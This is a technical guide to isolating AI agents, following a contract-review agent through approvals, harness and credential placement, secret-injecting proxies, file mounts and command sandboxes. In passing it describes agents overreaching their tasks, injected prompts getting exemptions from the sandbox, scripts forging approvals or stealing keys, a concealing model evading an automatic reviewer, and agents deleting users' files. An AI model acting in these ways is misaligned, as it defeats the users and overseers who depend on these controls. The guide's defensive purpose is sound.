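Office workers can still make useful decisions if they understand the approval prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language.

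Participants who decided on each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. Those who saw only the actions that a model referred to them blocked 53.9 per cent. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40 per cent, mainly because they told the assistant to ask first and then approved most of its requests. Plain wording seems to help, but even the best group let through about two in five overreaching actions after only 18 prompts.

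These results can't be compared directly with the 13.6 per cent from Anthropic's testers, who faced different actions in longer sessions. But the testers' low score suggests that professional experience offers little protection over a long series of prompts. Anthropic's rule should consider a user's attention as well as their expertise, because a developer who faces 200 prompts a day may need almost as firm a boundary as an office worker.

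### Approvals at the boundary

Approvals remain useful at the sandbox's boundary, and few actions need to cross it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. For the other 720, Codex asked to cross the boundary. A person would have had to review all of these requests without Auto-review, a separate agent that approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

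OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the feature changes who reviews an agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary, but leaves the sandbox's file and network limits unchanged. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more. The reviewer can make mistakes, and it sees only requests to cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless, or avoid review by acting inside the sandbox.

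People relax their oversight when they believe an agent is isolated. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This is sensible if the isolation works, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox limits the exposure only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

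The contract agent's search scripts should run without prompts in a sandbox that the company's technical staff have configured. The lawyer should decide questions that she can judge, such as whether the agent may send the finished report to a supplier. That prompt should name the document and the recipient in plain language. She should see few enough prompts to read each one. If a script needs a new package from the internet, the request should go to the technical staff, who can judge it better.

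## What to keep outside the sandbox: the harness and the credentials

The lawyer's approval protects the company only if the agent's scripts cannot forge it. The harness stores that approval and the key for calling the model, so the company has to decide whether to run the harness in the sandbox with the scripts or somewhere they cannot reach.

### Two places for the harness

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) compares two layouts. In one, the developer installs the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and sends it messages over the network. In the other, the agent runs on the developer's own server and calls a sandbox when it has code to run.

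Putting everything inside the sandbox, including the harness and credentials, is convenient because the agent starts with the same command as on a laptop and works on files directly. But a script that runs under the same account as the harness can usually read or change whatever the harness keeps there.

| | Harness inside the sandbox | Harness outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | A script may copy it, and a thief can then run up charges on the account | Scripts cannot read it |
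| Approvals | A script may forge an answer or skip the question | Scripts cannot change the answers |
| Billing records and audit logs | A script may alter any copy kept there | Scripts can print false output but cannot edit past entries |
| Recovery state | A script may change the history from which the agent resumes | The history is safe, though files in the workspace may be false |
| A sandbox crash | The loop stops, and any history not saved elsewhere is lost | The loop continues, but running programs and unsaved files are lost |

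A harness outside the sandbox can also give its tools different permissions. Chase quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that no part of an agent inside the sandbox can have more privileges than its shell. If that agent needs to search the web, every script it writes can reach the web too. An outside harness can offer a search tool while keeping the scripts offline. But each command then has to cross a network, and the delays add up when an agent runs many small commands.

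Anthropic tried both layouts in its hosted agent service. At first one container held everything, so losing the container meant losing the session. Engineers could not easily tell a harness bug from a network fault or a failed container, and they could not simply open a shell to investigate, because the container often held customers' data. Anthropic then separated the harness from the sandbox and stored each session's log outside both. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Sessions also no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. The median delay before the model's first output fell by about 60 per cent, and the 95th-percentile delay by more than 90 per cent.

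OpenAI gives security, durability and scale as reasons to separate the harness from the sandbox. Separation keeps credentials away from code that the model wrote, lets a run survive the loss of its container, and lets one run use several sandboxes or start one only when needed. OpenAI's developer guide allows running the harness inside the sandbox for convenience in prototypes. For other work, it suggests keeping authentication, billing, audit logs, human review and recovery state outside any single container.

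The company doesn't have to run the harness itself. In OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness and keeps the session, including its history, while the customer can supply the sandbox. Supplying the sandbox therefore doesn't keep the contracts in-house. It also doesn't make the service eligible for OpenAI's zero-retention option.

### How Claude Cowork changed its layout

The first version of Claude Cowork put the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent's loop ran under an ordinary account on the virtual machine's Linux system, and the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores secrets. Anthropic saw one clear advantage over Claude Code, which was that no process outside the sandbox had the authority to exempt a command from it. In Claude Code, an outside process decides whether each command has to run in the sandbox,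 and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to make an exception.

The weakness of this design was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine is unavailable, only shell commands fail, and the agent can still use its file and web tools.

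Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the agent's code can reach. That is a good argument about scripts, but in a local session the loop also edits files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly from the device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The application's own permission checks limit these actions, so a mistake in them could expose files that the virtual machine would have hidden.

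Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, broke when the machine was updated, and could not work with other local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. The decision is practical, but the sandbox no longer restricts these servers.

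Cowork has since changed again, and by default it now runs the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, one for each session. The only tokens in the sandbox are for that session, and they expire within hours. Tokens for connected services never enter it, because Anthropic's servers call those services. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the network limits. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that the agent can keep working while the user's computer is closed, but needs the desktop app to reach local files and tool servers. Cloud execution also keeps the agent's code off the user's machine, where researchers had used a Linux flaw to get from the virtual machine to the host's files, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*.

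Cowork's three layouts suggest that where the loop runs matters less than where the credentials and controls are kept. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) supports this with a similar mixed design for agents that automate work on code. The agent program runs in a container, a separate proxy holds its model key, and a gateway holds the credentials for its tools. But a harness inside the sandbox can't reliably enforce approvals against scripts running beside it, so GitHub makes the agent submit its changes to a component outside the sandbox, which checks them after the agent has finished.

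### Three ways to supply a credential

The simplest way to give an agent a secret is to put it in an environment variable or a file. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that the agent can then reveal the secret as well as use it. Most such secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, so if a script prints one, anyone who sees the output can use it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks still steer developers towards unencrypted environment variables.

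Secrets also end up in places where nobody meant to put them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, workspace files and settings files that every user could read. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even a read-only mount can expose cloud credentials and private keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a key pasted into a chat can spread to the conversation history, logs, notes and generated code. Any copy on the sandbox's disk may also end up in a snapshot.

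A safer method is to give the sandbox a short-lived token that works only for one session or task. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), recommends this because a stolen token then gives a thief less time and less access. Anthropic gave Cowork's virtual machine such a token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. For the contract agent, Monday's token could expire during the lawyer's review, and the harness would issue a new one when work resumes on Wednesday.

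Token expiry mostly prevents later use, since a script can copy a folder of contracts in a minute, well before a one-hour token expires. Anthropic also doubts that developers should rely on narrow permissions alone, because choosing them means assuming what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models are becoming more capable. When Anthropic's service still kept everything in one container, an attacker with the tokens there could have started new, unrestricted sessions.

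The third method keeps the real secret outside altogether. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and a proxy, a program that relays network requests, supplies the secret:

1. A script sends a request with the placeholder where the secret should go.
2. The proxy checks that the request is going to a service for which the secret is approved.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the secret and forwards the request.
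4. It passes the reply back, ideally after removing any copy of the secret.

Docker uses a proxy of this kind on the host for its local agent sandboxes. Encryption complicates the third step, because an ordinary proxy can't alter an encrypted request. Anthropic describes two solutions. The sandbox can trust a certificate from the proxy, which then decrypts each request, changes it and encrypts it again. Or the developer can give the agent a tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox. Jin and colleagues prefer the narrower approach, in which their broker grants the agent permission for a limited action without giving it a key. In Anthropic's hosted service, even the harness doesn't have access to the credentials for tools that make requests from outside the sandbox, because a proxy fetches them from a vault.

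Kenney and colleagues tested a product of this type made by Corvic, their employer. All 16 of their probes had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded as a logged-in user, although the key did not appear in the environment variables or in 12 common locations for credentials. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive also showed no key. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no network at all would have passed the leak tests. In another case, the product put a key in the wrong part of a request, so the service rejected it, but nothing leaked. These probes by the vendor's own staff show that the design works in ordinary use, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

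### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that runs each job in its own small virtual machine with no network card. The agent's harness runs inside the virtual machine, and Ghosh assumes that everything inside is hostile. The only ways out are channels to a program on the host. A separate program, the signer, approves or rejects each command from the host, outgoing connection or returned file change, and signs a record of the decision. Nothing in the virtual machine can reach the signer, and if the signer stops responding, no new command or connection can start.

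To let the agent use a GitHub key, an operator stores the key on the host and ties it to GitHub's exact host name and to one header, a labelled field in a web request. Scripts get only a placeholder that ends in 32 hexadecimal digits. If a script sends the placeholder to GitHub in the right header, the proxy swaps in the real key and records the key's name and destination, but never its value. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also removes the real key from GitHub's replies. The model key works the same way, so the agent's usual software can run without holding it.

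Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware, and all passed. In one, a test server received the real secret while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy refused the same placeholder in a different header. Each check covers a single example, so Ghosh also fuzzed 15 parts of the code, feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing exposed nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed all nine.

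The most serious fault arose because two programs could interpret the same malformed request differently. As a result, the proxy could have sent a real secret to another site while the record named only the approved one. The proxy now refuses such requests. A proxy that holds every secret and reads hostile input is an obvious target, and it is often newer than the isolation software around it. In Anthropic's own products, a custom proxy also failed while the established isolation software held.

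Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet put a capable agent in Tracekit Box and told it to get out. The first version omits the jailer, an extra layer that confines the virtual machine software on the host. In all the reported runs, the signer used the same account as the main host program, so another program under that account could have forged a record, though the agent could have done so only if it had escaped. Tracekit Box also doesn't record every process inside the virtual machine or check what an agent sends to an approved destination.

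A box lasts one hour by default, and a stopped box cannot resume. The company would therefore have to save the contract agent's files, then build a new box after the lawyer's review.

### Using a secret without seeing it

If the real key stays on the host, a script that searches the sandbox's files and memory finds only the placeholder, which is useless without the proxy. An attacker who controls the sandbox can use the key only until the sandbox shuts down, whereas a stolen key would work from elsewhere until it expired or someone revoked it.

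This protection fails if a secret arrives in a reply. Some services create new keys on request, and a proxy that removes only the old key from replies would let a new one through. The proxy should refuse requests for new keys unless the task needs them.

Hiding a key does not reduce what it can do. If the key to the document store permits deletion, a script can send a deletion request with the placeholder, and the proxy will replace the placeholder with the real key. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale up to 25. The threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that from a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. Kenney and colleagues sell a vault, so the small reduction they report for excess privileges is more convincing.

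The company therefore also has to limit the requests. *Caging the Agents* proposes a proxy that restricts their destination, rate and size. GitHub notes that an agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless contributions, so its system can cap them, for example at three proposed code changes per run. To enforce rules like these, the proxy has to parse each service's requests, which adds code that can go wrong. A read-only key for one folder is a simpler protection where the service offers it, because the service itself refuses a deletion even if the proxy mistakenly lets it through.

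### Requirements for the contract agent

- The harness runs on a server that the company controls, outside the sandbox. It keeps the model key, the lawyer's approvals, the audit log and the record of where work stopped.
- If the sandbox crashes, the harness starts another and continues from the last recorded step.
- No long-lived secret appears in the prompt, the workspace or the sandbox's environment. The technical staff check the contract folder for stray credentials before mounting it.
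- The key to the document store stays outside the sandbox and permits only reading, and only in the folder for this task.
- If a script needs another service, it gets a placeholder that works for that service alone. The proxy limits the permitted requests and logs each use of the secret.
- Any token that must enter the sandbox belongs to one session and expires during the two-day wait.
- The tool that sends the finished report runs outside the sandbox, and it checks the lawyer's approval of the document and recipient before sending anything.

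## Changing files and using mounted storage

Keeping keys and approvals outside the sandbox protects them from the contract agent's scripts, but the scripts still have to open the contracts. Developers often grant access to a folder as a single permission to read, write and delete files. Reading a file can lead to disclosure, writing to it can corrupt it, and deleting it can lose it. The contract agent needs to read the contracts and write to the one place where it builds its report, but it has no reason to change or delete a contract.

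Some harms are easier to notice and repair than others, and disclosure cannot be repaired at all. A lawyer who looks for a deleted contract will see that it is gone and can restore it from a backup. But if a script reformatting dates swaps the day and month of a renewal date, the error may go unnoticed until the notice period has passed, and a backup will help only if it predates the error.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 207 publicly reported cases in which an agent harmed files or someone demonstrated an attack that could. Overwriting and similar changes made up 44 per cent, deletion 39 per cent and leaked secrets 17 per cent. Where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data in 40 per cent of cases, and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair. Public reports probably overrepresent spectacular deletions, because leaks and small corruptions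 are easier to miss.

Ordinary file permissions don't cleanly separate changing a file from deleting it. On Linux and macOS, deleting a file normally requires write access to its folder, so a script can delete a read-only contract from a writable folder. A script with write access to the file itself can also erase its contents, as some agents in the study did. To protect a contract from loss, the company has to withhold permission both to change it and to delete it.

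### Checking where a path leads

A path gives the location of a file, such as "contracts/2026/acme.pdf". In OpenAI's toolkit, the paths in a developer's list of starting files are relative to the workspace. They can't start from the top of the file system or use ".." (the parent folder) to leave the workspace. OpenAI explains that this lets the same list work on a laptop, in Docker and with a hosted service. It also keeps the agent's files in one place, which makes them easier to protect.

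Checking the text of a path is not enough once the agent is running. A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another location. Suppose the contracts folder contains a link called "archive" that leads to the payroll records. The path "contracts/archive" looks harmless, but a program that opens it reaches the payroll. Anthropic therefore warns, in its account of Claude Cowork's file controls, that software must resolve symbolic links before it validates a path. A sound check has four steps:

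1. Join the requested path to the location of the workspace.
2. Follow every link and every ".." until only the real location remains.
3. Confirm that this location is inside an allowed folder. The check has to compare whole folder names, or "contracts-old" could pass as "contracts".
4. Open the same file that passed the check, so that a script cannot swap in a link between the check and the opening.

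Even this check misses hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is nothing to follow and the path looks ordinary. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that if a file in a mounted workspace is a hard link to one elsewhere on the host, the agent can read and change that file through its workspace name. A read-only mount stops the agent from changing the file but not from reading it. Copying the contracts into a new folder and mounting that folder avoids both problems.

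Keeping the other files out of the sandbox entirely is safer still. Docker describes an accident from November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to delete that folder, the shell expanded the tilde to the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory's contents instead. In a sandbox with its own empty home directory, the same mistake would not have deleted any of the user's files.

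Programs outside the sandbox still need to run the full check whenever they handle a path that the agent supplied. These include any file-editing tools in the harness that work directly on the host, as Cowork's do in local sessions, and the program that collects the finished report. If "report.pdf" is really a link, a collector that skips this check could follow it to a private file on the host and send that file to the lawyer's supplier.

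### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits the code running inside it, but those limits don't apply to files the code writes once they're used outside the sandbox. If a script in the sandbox writes a program to a shared folder and someone later runs it on the host, the program has that person's access to files and the network, even though the script never escaped the sandbox.

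People can also run such a file without meaning to. Software projects contain many files that other programs execute automatically, and Docker lists the ones to review after an agent has worked in a shared folder.

| File in the workspace | When its commands run |
|---|---|
| Git hook, a script attached to the version-control program Git | When someone commits or pushes changes |
| Build file | When someone builds the project or installs its packages |
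| Editor settings | When someone opens the project in the editor |
| Settings for an AI coding agent | When someone starts that agent in the project |
| Instructions for an automated build server | When someone pushes changes to the server |

Git hooks need particular care because Git doesn't list them among a project's changes, so a developer could read every change it shows and still miss a new hook.

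Anthropic found a related problem in Claude Code. When someone opened a project, the program read the project's settings before asking whether they trusted the folder. Those settings could define a hook, so if a developer downloaded a stranger's project to review it, a command chosen by the stranger could run before the developer answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

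The fix in each case was to postpone that step. Claude Code now interprets or runs a project's configuration only after the user has accepted the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. The same caution makes sense for a folder where a sandboxed agent has been working, even if the folder came from a trusted colleague.

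Although the contract agent doesn't write software, its spreadsheets can contain macros, which are small programs stored in the document. If a supplier's hidden instructions led the agent to add a macro to its table of renewal clauses, it could run on the lawyer's computer, outside the limits the company placed on the agent.

### Reviewing files before they leave

The sandbox's limits don't apply outside it, so a person or program has to check files as they cross its boundary, both for anything that could run and for information the recipient shouldn't have. OpenAI advises developers to review an agent's output before moving it out of the sandbox, especially if the agent can read private documents. Even without a malicious instruction, a report on one supplier could easily quote another supplier's prices.

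Reviewers miss things, however. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) had a small language model review about 500 lines of Python containing 11 planted backdoors. It found six when the code was loosely structured, and ten when the code followed strict conventions and a tool supplied the relevant documentation. Winninger calls the result preliminary, and an earlier version of the test, with a simpler review procedure and eight backdoors, gave the opposite ranking. The test at least shows that the same reviewer can do much better or worse depending on how the material is presented.

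The company can make the review easier by letting fewer files out. The contract agent has to deliver a report and a table, so a collector outside the sandbox could accept only those two files and reject links and any format that can contain macros. The lawyer would then have to judge only the content, which she understands. Scripts, logs and installed packages could stay in the sandbox until the company deletes it.

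### Copy-on-write

Review is much more useful if the changes haven't taken effect yet. Copy-on-write makes this possible by keeping the original files fixed and storing every change in a separate layer. To the agent, the two look like one ordinary folder:

1. When a script reads a file that nobody has changed, it gets the original.
2. When a script first writes to a file, the system makes a private copy and applies the change there.
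3. From then on, the agent's scripts get the private copy.
4. When a script deletes a file, the system hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place.
5. At the end, someone accepts the layer, which applies the changes to the originals, or discards it.

The method copies little data because most files never change. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a sandbox design that lets an agent explore several alternatives at once, shares unmodified files between the alternatives and copies a file only at the first write. Some file systems can also share the unchanged parts of a modified file, but others must copy all of a very large file to change one line. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reports that its file system creates a new layer in less than 350 microseconds and applies small changes in under a millisecond. Sandboxes increasingly include this feature. *Sandlock* (2026), for example, lets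 the user apply, discard or keep the captured changes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports the most thorough test with coding agents. Its researchers built a file system called YoloFS, which holds back all of an agent's changes and lists the added, modified, deleted and renamed files for the user. Unlike a permission prompt, this list shows what a command did. The user can accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent cannot accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by default, so the agent can inspect the effects and undo a mistake itself.

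The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, they took the harmful changes to be part of the task, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99 per cent of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less attention from the user with it. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how often agents will catch their own mistakes, but the original files are protected even when an agent misses the damage, because its changes stay in the separate layer.

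Copy-on-write doesn't prevent disclosure, because discarding a layer doesn't help after an agent has read a password. YoloFS therefore also blocks access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it. A user who accepts a layer without reviewing it can still let in a harmful hook or a false date.

An agent's changes can also conflict with a colleague's. Suppose the agent corrects a typing error in its copy of a contract on Monday, and a colleague adds an amendment to the original on Tuesday. If the lawyer accepts the agent's version on Wednesday, it could overwrite the amendment. *TClone* (2026) points out that existing agent sandboxes, including OpenAI's, offer no controlled way to merge an agent's changes with those a person makes at the same time. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, when agents make competing copies, the first one accepted invalidates the others. A company could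 similarly protect its staff's edits by rejecting the agent's version of a contract if anyone has edited the original since the agent first read it.

Stacking many layers can also slow an agent down. In *TClone*'s measurements, the first read of a shared one-megabyte file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no earlier layers and about 5.7 milliseconds with 50. The delay matters for an agent that tries hundreds of alternatives, but hardly for one that writes a single report.

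Git is a weaker safeguard, though many developers rely on it for the same purpose because it can show and reverse changes. It tracks only selected files, and developers often tell it to ignore large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent with write access can delete along with everything else.

### Three ways to share a folder

A writable mount is the simplest and riskiest arrangement. With a read-only mount, the agent works on its own copy or writes new files elsewhere, and a person collects the results. Copy-on-write is more convenient than a read-only mount but less convenient than a writable one.

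| | Writable mount | Copy-on-write layer | Read-only mount with manual collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals while the agent works | Change immediately | Stay fixed | Stay fixed |
| The person's job at the end | Find and reverse unwanted changes | Accept or discard the changes | Choose which files to copy out |
| Can the agent read everything in the folder? | Yes | Yes, unless a rule blocks it | Yes |
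| Typical failure | Damage is live before anyone looks | Someone accepts a bad or outdated change | Someone forgets to collect the work |
| Best suited to | Close collaboration on files with good backups | Edits to many existing files | New results from files that should not change |

Docker's local sandboxes offer both a writable mount and a "clone mode", in which the agent can read the developer's project but edits a private copy inside the sandbox. The agent's changes reach the original only when the developer fetches them. Docker stresses that the agent can still read everything in the mounted folder, including files that Git ignores. Winninger uses the same arrangement and collects the agent's work at the end of the day, deciding on each line of development separately. He considered a writable mount with an automatic check on incoming changes, but the read-only mount protects the project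 with one mechanism instead of two.

Docker also has a cloud service that mounts no local folders by default. Docker's *Sandboxes* warns that files there don't synchronise with the user's computer, so any work left in a deleted sandbox is lost. Each sandbox has a timer of at most 24 hours, and the user can choose to have the sandbox deleted when the timer runs out. With that setting, the contract agent's report would disappear before the lawyer had finished her two-day review.

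The contract agent creates new files from contracts that should stay as they are, so a read-only mount with manual collection suits it best. If the lawyers later ask it to correct details in hundreds of existing documents, copy-on-write would be more practical.

### Choosing the scope and mode of a mount

Mounting a folder involves deciding how much of the disk to expose and what the agent may do there. In 42 per cent of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. A narrow mount would have kept most of the affected files outside the project out of the agent's reach. Agents sometimes need other folders, and Docker lets users add them, with the option of making them read-only. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends adding folders only when the agent needs them, because each one gives the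 agent more to read or change.

Anthropic's Cowork lets users mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode suits an agent that has to add or revise files but not delete them. It offers less protection if the agent can still overwrite files, because overwriting can also destroy their contents. Businesses can also limit which folders their employees may mount.

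A recent accident shows why the mode matters as well as the scope. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox and published the story as a warning.

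A narrower mount might have spared some of those files, but the agent needed access to the document it was renumbering. A mount that let the agent read existing files and create new ones, but not delete or overwrite anything, would have prevented the loss. Claude would then have saved the renumbered version beside the original, and Baude would have had to replace the old file himself, which is little extra work on a task like this.

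Watching the agent closely is a poor alternative. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's account, since removed from Reddit, of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. The story is hard to confirm, but an ordinary deletion command could plausibly run that fast, and few people could read what was happening and stop it in time.

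### Remote storage

The company's contracts may be in cloud storage instead of a folder on the host. Amazon's S3 and similar services keep files as "objects" in containers called buckets. A program called a driver can make a bucket appear as a folder in the sandbox. As Vercel's *Mount remote storage* explains, the driver translates each read or write in that folder into a request to the remote service. Scripts can then use ordinary file commands, including those that delete files.

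Drivers differ in what they allow by default. According to Cloudflare's *Storage*, the default is to mount the whole bucket with write access. The developer can make the mount read-only or restrict it to a prefix, the shared beginning of a group of object names, which works much like a folder. Amazon's own driver is more restrictive. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), it can read existing files and create new ones but cannot modify existing files, and it deletes files only if the developer has enabled deletion. Scality's *Filesystem semantics* describes a driver with separate options for overwriting and deletion, where deleting a file immediately removes the object from S3.

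The cautious defaults can break a script that expects to edit a file in place. The contract agent avoids this by writing its table and report in the workspace and changing nothing in the mount.

A driver's settings restrict only the programs that use the driver. Vercel warns that if a developer passes the storage credentials into the sandbox, any process there can read them. A script could then contact the storage service directly and do anything the credentials allow, even if the mount is read-only. The limits on the credentials therefore matter more than the mount's settings. Vercel recommends temporary credentials that cover only the necessary bucket and actions, and OpenAI advises developers to confine storage credentials to the mount that needs them.

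Vercel and Cloudflare can also keep the credentials outside the sandbox, using proxies like those in the previous section. On Cloudflare, developers who connect to another company's storage currently have to switch this on, though it will become the default. Vercel's sample proxy passes on every request, including deletions, and Vercel tells developers to add their own checks. One suggestion is to tie each sandbox to its own prefix in the bucket, so that an agent working for one client can't open another client's files.

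### Why a rollback does not restore remote files

Rolling back a sandbox restores what the sandbox itself stored, but not the contents of a remote bucket. Daytona's *Mount External Storage* points out that such storage outlasts any one sandbox and that several sandboxes can share it. Automatically rewinding the bucket could therefore erase work that other agents and people had done in the meantime.

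OpenAI's snapshots skip mounted remote storage, which improves security for the contract company because a snapshot doesn't automatically copy every confidential contract. But if a script has copied some contracts into the workspace, the snapshot will include those.

The rule also means that a restored workspace may not match the remote files. Suppose the lawyer finds a mistake on Wednesday and returns the agent to Monday's snapshot. The agent's notes are then two days old, while the mounted folder contains Wednesday's contracts, including any that colleagues have amended. If the agent relies on its old table, it may report an outdated renewal date.

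The harness can guard against this by recording a fingerprint of each contract (a short value computed from the file's contents) when the agent first reads it. After the wait, the harness computes the fingerprints again and tells the agent to reread any contract that has changed. The company can recover from accidental changes or deletions only if the storage service keeps older versions and the agent's key doesn't let it delete them.

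### File and storage requirements for the contract agent

- The mount shows only the contracts for this task and is read-only, like the key to the document store.
- Scripts write to an output folder in the workspace. No other folder from the host appears in the sandbox.
- Any program on the host that receives a path from the agent resolves it completely before checking it, and refuses one that leads outside the allowed folder.
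- A collector outside the sandbox copies out only the report and the table. It rejects links and formats that can contain macros.
- The lawyer checks the report for other suppliers' confidential terms before anyone sends it outside the company.
- If the task ever includes editing contracts, the agent works in a copy-on-write layer. A person accepts the changes, and the system refuses a change to any contract that someone else has edited in the meantime.
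- The harness records a fingerprint of each contract, and the agent rereads those that changed during the two-day wait.
- The document store keeps older versions of the contracts that the agent cannot delete.

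## Running commands: how strong the isolation should be

The contract agent works on its files through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Shell access gives the agent far more power than permission to read or write files. A command can start any program on the machine, and that program can start others. A command can also install packages, many of which run their own scripts during installation. All of these programs and scripts can use any files, network connections, memory and processor time that the agent's account can reach.

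This generality also makes a shell so useful. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the shell. Its reported score on a standard set of programming tasks is in the same range as the scores of agents a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates.

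### Why a list of forbidden commands is not a boundary

Some developers let the agent use a shell but block dangerous commands. The software-repair agent in *FailureMem* (2026) rejects about 20 commands, including the usual ones for deleting, copying, downloading and installing, and stops any command that runs longer than 120 seconds.

Such a list catches common accidents, but a command's name doesn't reliably show what it will do. Many programs can delete a file or open a connection, and a general programming language can do both without using any command on the list. The contract agent needs Python for its search scripts, so the list would have to allow Python and would then restrict the agent very little. According to *Sandlock*, matching names cannot stop hostile code, because the code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

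Command names are still useful as signals. Sandlock, a process sandbox for Linux, lets the harness watch which programs start. When package installation ends and the agent's own scripts begin, the harness can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The name only triggers the block, which the sandbox then enforces whatever the scripts are named.

### What the sandbox has to enforce

Every program that a command starts needs the same limits as the command, or a script could escape its limits by launching a second script. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell designed for agents, puts each command in its own sandbox, and all its subprocesses inherit the restrictions. Inheritance doesn't cover programs that were already running on the host. If a script could send one of them a request to open a file, that program would open it with its own rights, so Flowsh also blocks messages from the sandbox to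 host programs. It clears inherited environment variables too.

The command must also be unable to gain privileges. Some programs run with more rights than the person who starts them, such as the Linux program that changes passwords, which has to edit a file that ordinary users cannot. A process can block such increases for itself and all its descendants by setting a "no new privileges" flag, which it cannot later remove. The agent should also run under an ordinary account. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start as an administrator in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

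Finally, the sandbox has to cap the resources that a command can consume.

| Resource | What can happen without a cap | A usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A script waits forever for input | A program outside the sandbox kills all of the command's processes at a deadline |
| Memory | One huge scanned contract uses up the host's memory, and other programs fail | The kernel limits the memory of the whole group of processes |
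| Disk | Temporary files fill the disk | The sandbox gets a storage quota or a virtual disk of fixed size |
| Processes | A faulty script keeps starting copies of itself | The kernel refuses to start any more |

Linux can enforce the memory and process limits with control groups, or cgroups, which count what a group of processes uses. *Sandlock* avoids them so that it needs no special set-up. Instead, a supervising program adds up the memory that a command requests and kills the command if the total exceeds the limit. This is adequate for accidental overuse, but according to the paper, cgroups are stronger against code designed to exhaust the kernel's memory.

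The available limits also depend on the operating system. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents whose macOS sandbox restricts writing, network access and running time but does not cap memory or the number of processes. An agent that passes every test on a Linux server may therefore be less restricted on a colleague's Mac.

The same system includes the time limit and resource ceilings in the tool's description, so the model has them while planning. If a command reaches a limit, the result shows which resource was involved and whether a retry is safe. Without that information, the contract agent might mistake a memory limit for a bug in its script and run the same search again.

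### A process sandbox, step by step

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, describe a small sandbox that needs neither Docker nor administrator rights. They use it to train agents that work through a command line. It runs each command as follows:

1. A filter rejects text that matches known patterns for mass deletion or for programs that endlessly copy themselves.
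2. A launcher starts a new process with its own, empty network. It also disconnects keyboard input, so that no program can wait for an answer that will never come.
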